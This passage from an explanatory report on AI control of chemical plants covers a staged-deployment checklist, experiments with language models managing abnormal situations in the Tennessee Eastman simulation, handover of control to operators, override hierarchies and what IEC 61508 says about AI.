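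Luo and colleagues come closer to such evidence. They report that their AI kept within the required temperatures and flows about as often as the conventional controller did. They also report that they found some data faults only because control had been switched away from the AI, and that they fixed software while the experiment was running. Companies have little reason to publicize trials they abandon, so published accounts probably make these systems look more dependable than they are.

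Since advice can also save energy, the company should compare closed loop with advisory mode rather than with no AI. If advice saves 6% of the reactor's steam and closed loop saves 8%, only the extra 2 percentage points support giving the AI control. Reducing operators' work may be another reason to do so, as it was at Google.

Advice can improve safety too. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant, tested by Chevron and TotalEnergies, that predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have sounded. If the warning came 5 minutes early, an operator at the example reactor who needs 9 of the 10 minutes between alarm and trip would have 6 minutes to spare instead of 1. The article does not report how many alarms the assistant missed or wrongly predicted, which a buyer would need to know.

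In water treatment, the company RL Core works with operators to set hard limits on quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds before its AI goes live. One of its engineers, interviewed in Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), reports efficiency gains of 10% to 20% in some projects. Those gains measure how well the AI does its job, so a buyer who wants to judge whether the plant is safe should ask how the limits were tested.

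### A checklist for moving to the next stage

Before each move, the company should write down its answers and name a person who can refuse permission even if the project is late. If the answer to any question is "no", the AI stays at its current stage.

From the simulator to shadow mode:

- Does the simulator reproduce the plant's past upsets?
- Does the AI handle every fault that the existing controls handle, with its authority limit switched off?
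- Has it passed on simulated plants that differ from the one it trained on?

From shadow mode to advisory mode:

- Does the AI produce a valid command on time, even when readings are missing or wrong?
- When engineers change one input, does the AI's output or prediction change in the right direction and by about the right amount?
- Has the company measured the plant's performance without the AI?

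From advisory mode to closed loop on one unit:

- Have engineers reviewed every proposal that operators refused or altered?
- Has the AI brought the simulated plant back from deviations that operators never allowed on the real one?
- Have engineers tested the authority limit, the fallback controller and the operator's off switch on the unit itself?
- Has the company defined a failure and decided which results will end the trial?
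- Would closed loop bring a benefit that advice does not?

From one unit to wider use:

- Has the same version run long enough to support the failure rate that the company claims, using 3/n if there were no failures?
- Did the trial cover the seasons, raw materials and production rates that the AI will meet?
- Are alarms, demands on the trip and operator interventions no more frequent than under the old controls?
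- Will each new unit go through shadow mode, and each new version through the tests again?
- Can the operators on the quietest shift supervise all the units at once?

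## Language models and the abnormal situations left to operators

An AI that saves steam on a distillation column works mostly while the column behaves roughly as engineers expected. A controller's operating envelope is the range of conditions engineers designed and tested it for. An abnormal situation is a plant condition outside that envelope that the ordinary controls cannot correct, and operators have nearly always handled these situations. In 2026 several research groups tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take over this work.

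### Why this work stayed with people

Suppose the example reactor's temperature reading slowly rises while its cooling-water meter shows a normal flow. If the meter has stuck and the pump is failing, the operator should start a spare pump. If deposits have built up in the jacket, the operator should reduce the feed. If the thermometer reads too high, the reactor is at its normal temperature, and more cooling would only let unreacted liquid collect. The operator has to work out which instruments are right before choosing a remedy.

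In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, a preprint from August 2026, Khalid Alhazmi of the Saudi chemical company SABIC gives a similar explanation for the limits of automation. To hold a temperature steady, a controller needs only a formula that turns a measurement into a command. Managing an abnormal situation means noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause from incomplete and contradictory measurements, deciding whether to act, and shutting the plant down if nothing else will work.

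A driverless metro train can simply stop when something unexpected happens. A chemical plant that stops loses production and must later restart, and Alhazmi notes that accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and start-ups. But keeping the plant running can be worse, as it was at Milford Haven.

Language models are candidates for this work because they can process alarms, written procedures and equipment descriptions together. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one to suggest recovery actions, with separate software checking every suggestion before it reaches the plant. Alhazmi built such a system and measured its performance.

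### The Tennessee Eastman experiment

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated plant, based on a real one, that engineers have used since 1993 to compare control methods. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in any of three vessels gets too high or too low.

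Alhazmi took a published control system for this plant and switched off the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and the override loops, which reduce production as the plant nears a limit. The remaining loops served as the basic controls, and the complete system as the standard of comparison.

The experiment used 13 scenarios, each lasting up to 48 simulated hours:

- in five, the basic controls can handle the disturbance, so the right response is to do nothing
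- in five, the disturbance causes a trip under the basic controls
- in three, the plant has to change to a product grade that the basic controls cannot reach

Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, giving 39 episodes, 15 of them dangerous. An episode counted as a success if the plant ran for all 48 hours without a trip or a shutdown.

The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high "reasoning effort", a setting that allows more computation before each answer. It had no special training for the task. The software called it when a new alarm sounded and also every two hours, up to 12 times in an episode. Each time, the model had to choose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one of these actions:

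- change one of nine setpoints
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops
- run one of four prepared procedures, which cut production by 25% or 50%, lowered the pressure, or moved the plant to its lowest stable rate
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way

A checker compared each proposed action with fixed limits on its range, size and frequency. If the action would change a setpoint or switch on a control component, the checker also simulated the next six hours with and without it. It rejected actions that would cause a trip, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or use up too much of the pressure or temperature margin. The model could revise a rejected action once.

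### One decision, step by step

One dangerous scenario begins with a disturbance in the composition of the reactants. In one of its three episodes, the first decision went as follows:

1. After 2.9 hours the reactor-pressure alarm sounded, and the software called the model.
2. The software gave the model a summary of the measurements. This included the distance to each limit, the time left at the present trend, any measurements that disagreed with each other, and a projection of what would happen if nothing changed.
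3. The model used a simulator to test the effect of switching on the composition trims. The simulator had no information about the actual disturbance.
4. The model returned its diagnosis and its chosen action.
5. The checker applied its limits, ran its own simulation and accepted the action.
6. The action took effect three minutes after the call.

In a dangerous episode that Alhazmi plots, the model switched on the trims, cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant then ran for the full 48 hours, but under the basic controls it tripped after about 6 hours.

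### The results and the three failures

Alhazmi repeated the experiment with Sonnet-5 at low effort and with two other companies' models.

| Controls | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Correct diagnosis at least once, of 39 | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 24 | – | – |
| Complete engineered controls | 39 | – | – |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 33 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 32 | $1.31 |
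| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | $0.07 |

The basic controls tripped in all 15 dangerous episodes. Sonnet-5 at high effort prevented all 15 trips and named the correct cause each time. Across the four model configurations, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip.

Sonnet-5 at low effort failed to handle a disturbance in reactant composition during high production. It misdiagnosed the disturbance as a sticking valve, switched on the override loops and kept changing setpoints. The disturbance continued, and the stripper filled until the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. With the same noise, Sonnet-5 at high effort diagnosed the composition problem and switched on the trims. Because switching them on temporarily upsets the liquid levels, it also cut production in stages. One pair of episodes cannot show how much the effort setting matters in general, but it is enough reason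 for a company to repeat its tests if the setting changes.

GLM-5.2 caused a trip in a scenario that required no action. The feed composition was varying randomly, and the basic controls could compensate for the variation. The model diagnosed several faults at once, switched on both missing control components, cut production and moved setpoints. These changes drained the stripper, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.

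In its other failure, GLM-5.2 first diagnosed the problem correctly and switched on the composition trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened. It changed setpoints in response, which raised the stripper level until the plant tripped.

Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, although only the GLM-5.2 case led to a trip. They prevented 59 of the 60 trips in dangerous episodes. At those rates, a plant with more than 59 harmless disturbances for each dangerous one would trip more often with the models than without them. This estimate depends on a single trip, so the true break-even point could be very different. A company would need to count its harmless disturbances before it could predict whether a model would reduce the number of trips.

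### What the language model contributed

Alhazmi concludes that a language model can manage abnormal situations without a human in the loop. The experiment's comparisons give reasons to doubt that the plant needed one.

The complete engineered controls also stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. A short table of fixed rules did equally well, given the same summary and available actions. It cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the two missing components if alarms persisted, and adjusted the relevant setpoint after a level alarm. The simple solution to the dangerous scenarios was therefore to switch on the components that the experimenter had switched off. Alhazmi acknowledges this and says that situations with no prepared remedy would be a harder test.

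The main model was also more cautious than the engineered controls. In the dangerous episodes its average peak pressure was 23 kPa lower, but it ran the reactant feed about 19% lower. An operator could also accept a lower feed rate in exchange for lower peak pressure.

Diagnosis is where the model did better. It named the cause in 15 of 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in 2. The scoring was generous, because an episode counted as correct if any one of the model's answers was right. If one diagnosis in 12 is correct, someone guessing at random on four calls would be right at least once with probability

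1 − (11/12)⁴ ≈ 0.29.

With 12 calls, the probability is 0.65. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a score of 15 out of 15, but the model's final diagnosis was correct less often than this score suggests. An operator who had to act on the latest answer would sometimes have had the wrong one.

The rule table is also a weak baseline, because its rules respond to alarms and do not look for causes. *OperAItor* used a simple program that compared symptoms with a catalogue of known faults. The program ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and 18 for GPT-5 mini. Much of the language models' advantage in diagnosis may therefore disappear when the conventional software is designed to diagnose faults.

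The models may also have had an advantage that they would lack at a company's own plant. Language models learn from public text, and engineers have published a great deal about the Tennessee Eastman process, including the control system that Alhazmi used. The models could have seen the published solution in training, although the prompt did not contain it.

#### The checker

Alhazmi reran the main model's 39 episodes, first without the checker's simulation and then with no checker at all. The plant stayed within limits every time. In the original run, the simulation had rejected nothing, and the fixed limits had rejected three proposals that were at or barely beyond a limit. Alhazmi reasonably concludes that the model made good decisions without depending on the checker.

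These runs also don't show that the checker can stop a dangerous command, because it never had to. In the three episodes that ended in a trip, it had accepted every command that went to the plant. The trips developed over many hours from commands that each looked acceptable. Rosenthal found the same weakness in checking proposals one at a time. Alhazmi removed the checker only for the best-performing version of Sonnet-5. The fixed limits had rejected 10 to 27 proposals in each of the other three configurations, and nobody tested what would have happened if those proposals had gone ahead.

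Checking did affect the results in *OperAItor*. When GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes, the plant stopped in 9 of 20 scenarios if the only check was whether a command could run. It stopped in 5 when either a simulation or fixed rules checked the proposals, and in 11 when a second call to the same model judged them. The simulation started from an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, which would be impossible with a real plant. Each combination also ran only once. Even so, a company should not rely on Alhazmi's result to justify leaving out the checker, especially with a weaker model.

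#### What the 15 dangerous episodes can prove

By the same reasoning as for a trial without failures, 15 successes in 15 dangerous episodes give a 95% upper limit on the failure probability of

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

That is above the 0.1 limit for an alarm response to count as a protection layer, so 15 successes are too few to show that even this limit is met.

The formula also assumes 15 independent episodes, but there were only five dangerous scenarios, each repeated with different noise. If the three runs of a scenario amount to a single test, the upper limit is

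1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

Alhazmi chose dangerous disturbances that the complete engineered controls could handle, rather than a random sample of plant faults, so keeping the plant running was always possible. An orderly shutdown counted as a failure, and none of the 156 episodes ended in one, including the three in which the plant tripped. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model would shut down a plant that it could not save.

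No operators took part for comparison. An experienced operator might have prevented all 15 trips too, or might have missed several.

### When a sensor gives false readings

Alhazmi added no sensor faults, although contradictory measurements are a large part of what makes abnormal situations difficult. A trial at the Swedish research institute RISE did include a sensor fault. The electronics trade paper Elektroniktidningen reported in November 2026 that AI agents in the trial had monitored a simulated timber-drying kiln, where they had to diagnose faults and could request actions within set limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, and none of the agents identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, but no alarm sounded.

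The article does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often a good model would miss such a fault. The trial is part of a RISE-led project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. The result is early, since the project runs until April 2029 according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project record from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova.

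Joakim Eriksson, who built the kiln simulator, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. RISE is working on ways to give agents more context, such as where a sensor is, what it measures and which values are plausible. A reading of 50 °C is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system.

A small change in the information given to the model also had a large effect in Alhazmi's experiment. In one scenario, the product grade had to fall from 54% to 40%. The summary gave the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. The model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. When the summary also stated the difference, the error fell to 0.2 points.

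Slow drift is hard to detect because the control loop compensates for it. Suppose the example reactor's thermometer reads a further 0.5 °C too low each day (an illustrative rate). The controller keeps the reading at 80 °C, so after 20 days the reactor is at 90 °C. Every trend on the screen is flat, and an alarm that uses the same thermometer does not sound. A language model that receives only these readings has no evidence of the drift. If the software also reads the safety trip's separate thermometer, the two readings will differ by 2 °C after four days. Subtracting one from the other is enough to find the fault, and the language model could then help to work out which thermometer is wrong.

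*OperAItor* tested a sudden sensor error instead. The pressure reading dropped to 1.2 bar below the true value. A controller set to hold the reading at 3.0 bar would let the real pressure rise towards 4.2 bar, beyond the first protective limit of 4.0. Within a minute, a statistical monitor trained on how 42 signals normally vary together confirmed that something was wrong, without using a language model. Finding the cause was harder, because a false pressure reading and a restricted vent produce similar early symptoms. The simulated safety system used the true pressure, so the sensor error could not disable the trip.

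A sudden jump is easier to notice than a drift. When a vent valve lost capacity over ten minutes, the same monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm the problem. Neither test covers a sensor that drifts over weeks, which is probably the more common problem in a plant and the closest to what the RISE agents missed.

### Advice, bounded action or neither

The evidence supports using a language model as an adviser on the cause of an abnormal situation, if the operator has time to check its answer. In *OperAItor*, both language models and the simple diagnostic program included a true fault among their top three suggestions in all 20 scenarios. A display could therefore show the most likely causes together, with the evidence for and against each and a check to distinguish them. *OperAItor*'s diagnosis agent already produces answers in this form. Such a display might make operators less likely to accept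 a single wrong diagnosis, although nobody has tested that here. An operator with enough time to decide could also refuse some of the needless interventions.

Support for letting the model act within limits is much weaker. Where engineers had prepared a remedy, fixed rules worked just as well as the model, and a company can test a short table of rules far more thoroughly than a language model. A model would be most valuable where nobody had prepared a remedy, but Alhazmi did not test such cases. Rosenthal's language model sometimes abandoned its purity specification, which is another reason for caution.

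Some faults leave too little time for a model to advise an operator. In *OperAItor*, the failure of one pump stopped the distillation column in about seven minutes if nobody intervened. A model that acted directly might prevent the shutdown, but the experiment paused the simulated plant while the model worked, so it cannot show whether the model would have been fast enough. *From Detection to Action* (2026) includes the time a language model needs among its research questions. If a pump fails, a fixed rule can start the spare within seconds.

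None of these experiments justifies counting a language model as a protection layer or removing the operator. The work at the example reactor could be divided as follows.

| Task in an abnormal situation | Who or what should do it | What the language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the reactor is warming | The operator | A ranked list of causes and the checks that separate them |
| Start the spare cooling pump when the main one stops | A fixed rule | A warning that the pump's behaviour has changed |
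| Halve the feed at 90 °C | A fixed rule | An explanation of the cut for the operator |
| Restore the feed | The operator | A reminder to check for unreacted liquid |
| Stop the plant | The operator, or the trip at its limit | A recommendation to stop early |

A company that wants to give the model authority over one of these tasks should first show that the model does better than the fixed rule or the operator. The tests should include drifting sensors, faults with no prepared remedy, and cases where the right decision is to shut down. The simulated plant should keep running while the model works out its response. If the model passes, it can move to shadow mode, where engineers can count how often it would have intervened unnecessarily.

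## Handing control back to the operator

Most closed-loop designs rely on a person or another system to take over when the AI should no longer be in control. The company has to specify what triggers the handover, where control goes and what the operator receives. In most cases, control should go first to the fallback controller because it can start at once, whereas the operator needs time to catch up before deciding what happens next.

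### Six triggers

The table lists six reasons to take control away from the AI at the example reactor. All the reactor's figures below are again illustrative.

| Trigger | How to detect it | Where control should go first |
|---|---|---|
| Operator request | A switch wired to the basic control system, bypassing the AI | The operator, or the fallback controller if the operator prefers |
| Leaving the operating envelope | Comparison of present conditions with those in the AI's tests | The fallback controller, with the trip still acting at its limit |
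| Disagreement between sensors | Two instruments that should match differ for longer than a set time | A reduced feed and a fixed jacket temperature while the operator finds the fault |
| Model drift | The AI's predictions keep missing in the same direction | The operator, with the AI in advisory mode |
| Loss of communication | A regular signal from the AI stops | The fallback controller |
| Suspected intrusion | Unexpected logins, altered software, or commands missing from the AI's log | A fallback controller on separate equipment, or a shutdown through the trip |

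An operator who asks for control should get it without giving a reason or waiting for the AI to agree.

Software has to check combinations of measurements to detect that the plant has left the operating envelope. Suppose engineers tested the AI with the feed between 80% and 105% of normal and the cooling valve between 40% and 70% open. A feed of 105% with the valve 40% open is within both ranges, but the engineers may never have tested so much heat with so little cooling. The fallback controller also has an operating envelope. If the plant has left both envelopes, it should shut down unless engineers have prepared another safe state for it.

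When two thermometers disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong, but a third thermometer usually does. With only two, the fallback controller may be using the faulty one, so it is no safer than the AI. Assuming the higher reading is right protects against overheating, but if that reading is wrong, the extra cooling lets unreacted liquid collect.

Model drift is a growing mismatch between the plant and the AI's model of it. Each error may be too small to notice, so engineers add them up. Let *d* be the amount, in °C, by which the reactor's temperature change over five minutes exceeds the AI's prediction. A running total *S* then follows

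S(new) = max(0, S + d − 0.05).

The 0.05 is an allowance for harmless errors. Keeping the total at or above zero prevents a long accurate period from hiding a later problem. Suppose the company withdraws the AI's authority when *S* reaches 1. If the reactor warms by 0.1 °C more than predicted in every cycle, the AI loses its authority after 20 cycles, or 100 minutes. With an error of 0.06 °C, it takes 100 cycles, or a little over eight hours. A second total can track errors in the other direction.

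Drift this slow rarely requires a sudden handover. The company can return the AI to advisory mode at the start of a day shift, when engineers are present to look for the cause. If the cause is deposits in the jacket, retraining the AI would only teach it to treat a fouled jacket as normal.

The reactor's temperature may not reveal such a problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warns that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting its effects until it no longer can. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure. The pilot was unaware of this until the autopilot gave out, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Engineers should therefore watch the cooling valve's position as well as the temperature.

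The basic control system can detect a loss of communication if the AI sends it a number that increases by one every ten seconds. If the number does not change for thirty seconds, the basic control system switches to the fallback controller. Checking only that a signal is present is less reliable, because a crashed program may leave its last message on the line. The fallback controller has to be on the plant's side of the broken connection. If the operator's screen uses the same connection, the operator cannot take over either.

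After an intrusion, both the commands and the readings on the operator's screen may be false. Unless engineers can show that the attacker could not have reached the fallback controller and its instruments, the operator should shut the plant down with a hard-wired emergency stop. Weaker evidence of an intrusion, such as a few failed logins, justifies disconnecting the AI but not stopping the plant, because otherwise anyone could stop the plant by entering the wrong password a few times.

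The AI should not resume control by itself when a trigger clears, because the operator may be in the middle of a repair.

### The hardest task for the least prepared person

An AI that returns control only when conditions become unusual hands the plant to the operator when it is hardest to control. Bainbridge argued that supervising automation also leaves people badly prepared to take over.

Handing control back can be difficult partly because physical skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. A former expert who has spent a year watching the AI may control the plant like a beginner, and may then be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own correction.

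Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the temperature in the example reactor rises by 1 °C a minute, the reactor trips 10 minutes after the alarm. An operator who starts catching up when the alarm sounds may still be doing so when the reactor trips.

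Telling the operator to watch more closely is not enough. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also doubted that future operators would have the skills of those who supervised the automated plants of 1983, who had often run them by hand. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats her point that someone monitoring a plant without these skills would not know what to look for and could not take over.

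*Human control of AI systems* cites Air France flight 447 as a case in which people could neither work out why their systems had failed nor resolve the situation. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, their readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Control had passed to the crew immediately, with no time for them to understand the situation first.

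### Evidence from people who supervise automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of Bainbridge's argument by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. When the expert system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much control they had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the task to passively receiving information.

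A 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. According to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, it found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when it failed. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

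More automation went with better performance in routine work (an average rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) but worse performance after a failure (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. This suggests that letting an AI choose the command affects performance more than letting it diagnose the plant. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

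In a newer experiment, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues asked 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and for the other half it changed the aircraft's altitude itself. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students whose automation changed altitudes took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many.

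Studies of professional operators have found different results. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. As automation increased, the crews' awareness increased and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in that study never failed. It helped crews carry out procedures, and the fault was in a plant valve. The awareness questions covered which quantities mattered, not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of touch as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real workplaces. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues report that results from expert participants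 in another complex simulation confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

The nuclear study tested experienced crews, but they dealt with a plant fault while their automation kept helping them. An operator who takes over from an AI loses that help. The laboratory studies tested that loss, but on people with little experience. A company therefore cannot use either to estimate how many seconds its operators need to take over, and should time them itself. An experiment lasting a few hours also cannot measure how skills fade over months.

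### The handover step by step

The operator should get a warning before control returns, if the cause of the handover can be predicted. A broken network connection can't be, but a gradual change in plant conditions often can. Suppose engineers tested the reactor's AI with cooling water up to 25 °C, and the water is now at 23 °C and warming by 1 °C an hour. Software can warn the operator two hours before the water leaves the tested range and the AI hands back control.

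With the warning, the operator needs a short statement of what the AI has been doing and why. At the reactor, it might contain the following:

- the AI cut the feed to 92% of normal at 14:05 because the cooling valve was almost fully open
- it has ignored one of its two thermometers since 13:50
- its next command would have been a further cut

Software outside the AI should take the commands and readings from the plant's records. The AI can supply the reasons, but the screen should label them as the AI's estimates, because an AI that has misjudged the plant will also give the wrong reason. The main readings should also appear on a display that works without the AI. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who are used to computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if those displays disappear in an emergency.

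The command should not jump when control changes hands. Suppose the fallback controller calculates the jacket setpoint as

jacket setpoint = I − 2(T − 80),

where *T* is the reactor temperature and *I* is the controller's integral term. The reactor is at 82 °C, the AI has set the jacket to 55 °C, and *I* has stayed at 65 while the fallback controller was idle. If it took over now, it would set the jacket to 61 °C and warm a reactor that is already too hot. Setting *I* to 59 just before the switch makes the new setpoint 55 °C, the same as the old one. Engineers call this a bumpless transfer.

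A smooth transfer preserves the last command, so it is wrong when that command is suspect, such as after an intrusion or a sensor fault. The fallback controller should then move to a known safe command at a limited rate.

The last step is a holding state, in which the plant can safely stay while the operator catches up. For the reactor, this could be 70% of the normal feed, with the fallback controller keeping the temperature at 80 °C. Stopping the feed would leave the operator to manage a restart. Engineers should show that the plant can stay in the holding state for much longer than the operator needs. The plant has no safe holding state after a complete loss of cooling water, so it has to shut down. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

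Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports a test of a similar idea with 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. (The study also appeared in a journal as *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022).) On a realistic simulator, a refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate part of the plant and find a valve that had stayed open although the screen showed it as closed.

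In a test where a valve failed, a program called "safe park" reduced the operator's work from about 120 moves to about 8. Operators reported a lower workload with the program, and the plant burned off less gas before they found the failed valve. Cutting the number of alarms from about 250 to about 5 also reduced the workload, but made little difference to the gas burned. The operators knew in advance that a valve would fail, though not which one, and their plant had used the program for years. The test supports automating the routine moves after an upset, but it did not include a return of control from an AI.

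### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, but she presented no trial of this. At the Yokkaichi column, where the AI used 40% less steam than operators had used by hand, one hour of manual control in each twelve-hour shift would raise steam use by about 6%. Manual periods also take place when the plant is stable, so operators keep their feel for the process but get little practice with faults.

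Operators can practice handling faults in a simulator. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how the process behaves, but teaching fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. A useful drill would start with the AI in control and the operator busy with something else, then return control partway through a fault. Because operators get less practice when automation rarely needs them, Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training. The experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis did not use training in which people experience the automation failing, so they did not measure how much such training helps.

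Operators can also keep part of the work throughout. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of sharing a task between a person and a computer, using 30 students who had to clear moving targets from a screen. The students dealt with the most targets when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. Playing a game in ten-minute trials is very different from running a reactor, but the result agrees with the meta-analysis. For slow decisions, such as restoring the feed, the company loses little by leaving the choice to the operator.

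Adaptive allocation changes the division of work according to the situation or the operator's condition. Griffiths and colleagues looked for suitable warning signs by asking students about their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. When students reported a higher workload or more fatigue than was usual for them, they were less likely to catch the conflicts that the automation missed. But an earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload. Students in that experiment also responded more slowly when their trust rose, whereas in the new one they caught more conflicts when it rose. These signs are too inconsistent to use in deciding who should control a reactor. Each change of allocation is also another handover that the operator has to notice and understand.

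### One operator and six units

Suppose one operator supervises six AI-controlled units. Each unit returns control twice in a 30-day month, and each return takes 30 minutes of the operator's attention. The 12 returns take 6 hours a month, which looks easy to manage.

If the returns are independent, two will rarely overlap. The other five units make 10 returns a month, which take 5 of the month's 720 hours. When one unit returns control, the chance that the operator is still busy with another is therefore

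5/720 ≈ 0.007.

With 12 returns a month, the expected number of overlaps is

12 × 5/720 ≈ 0.083 a month,

or about one a year. By the same reasoning, three units would need the operator at once only about once in 360 years.

But the units share electricity, cooling water, a network and perhaps the same AI software. Suppose 10% of each unit's returns come from disturbances that affect all six. Each unit still returns control twice a month, but all six now return it at the same moment 2.4 times a year, or about once every five months.

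| | Independent returns | 10% from shared disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a month | 12 | 12 |
| Separate overlaps between two units | About 1 a year | About 0.8 a year |
| All six units at once | Practically never | 2.4 times a year |

Handling six returns one after another takes three hours, so the last unit waits two and a half hours before the operator begins work on it. The real wait may be longer, because a power failure also sets off alarms and telephone calls. An average of 6 hours a month does not reflect these waits, so the company should base its staffing on the shared disturbance.

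If every unit has a holding state that lasts at least three hours without attention, one operator may be enough. Otherwise the company needs more people who can arrive in time, or fewer units per operator. It should decide in advance which unit the operator helps first, starting with the one that will reach its limit soonest.

### Who may override whom

The safety trip should override the AI, the fallback controller and the operator. The operator should be able to override the AI and the fallback controller. The AI should not override any of the others, although it can recommend that the operator reconsider. An engineer or vendor working remotely should need the operator's consent to give control back to the AI.

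The operator's power also needs limits. At Three Mile Island, operators reduced the emergency cooling that the plant needed. Bainbridge quotes an early observation that people overrode a computer much more often when their workload was heavy, which is also when they have least time to check their reasons. The limits should depend on whether a command moves the plant toward or away from a safe state. At the reactor, an operator should always be able to cut the feed or start a shutdown. Above 90 °C, the basic control system should block any increase in the feed. After a cut, it could require the operator to restore the feed as gradually as the AI must, unless a shift supervisor agrees to a faster increase.

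A limit that only blocks an increase can rely on a single high temperature reading, because a false reading would at most lose some production. A system that acts against the operator's wishes needs stronger evidence than a single sensor, which is all the 737 MAX's software relied on.

A maintenance bypass of the trip should require a second person's permission and end automatically after a set time. Nobody should be able to bypass the trip to keep the plant running during an upset.

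Switching off the AI is different, because the plant should be safe without it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. Managers should find out why operators do this before they restrict it. The operators may be protecting their skills, or they may have noticed a fault missing from the AI's records.

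## What standards, regulators and security agencies require

A company that has settled the technical questions still has to find out what the law allows and what an inspector or court would expect. As of November 2026, no general law in the EU, Britain or the United States forbids an AI from controlling a chemical reactor, and none sets out in detail what the company must do first.

Laws bind everyone they cover, but a technical standard binds a company only if a law, permit or contract requires it. Inspectors often use standards to judge good practice even so. Guidance is not binding, but it can matter after an accident. Ladkin observes that courts treat even purely informative documents from the standards bodies as evidence of how engineers think things should be done.

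### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) argue in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They rely on one row of a table of software techniques in Part 3 of the 2010 edition.

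The table rates each technique at the four safety integrity levels. It gives AI no recommendation at level 1 and rates it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university text, Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" means the standard strongly advises against a technique, and that anyone who still uses it should justify the choice. The standard therefore discourages AI at levels 2 to 4 but does not ban it.

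The row is also narrower than the claim. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults. Part 7 of the standard describes the technique with some approval. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, quotes Part 7 as saying that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". Part 7's description depends on rules that engineers can derive from a specification, so it fits an expert system better than a neural network.

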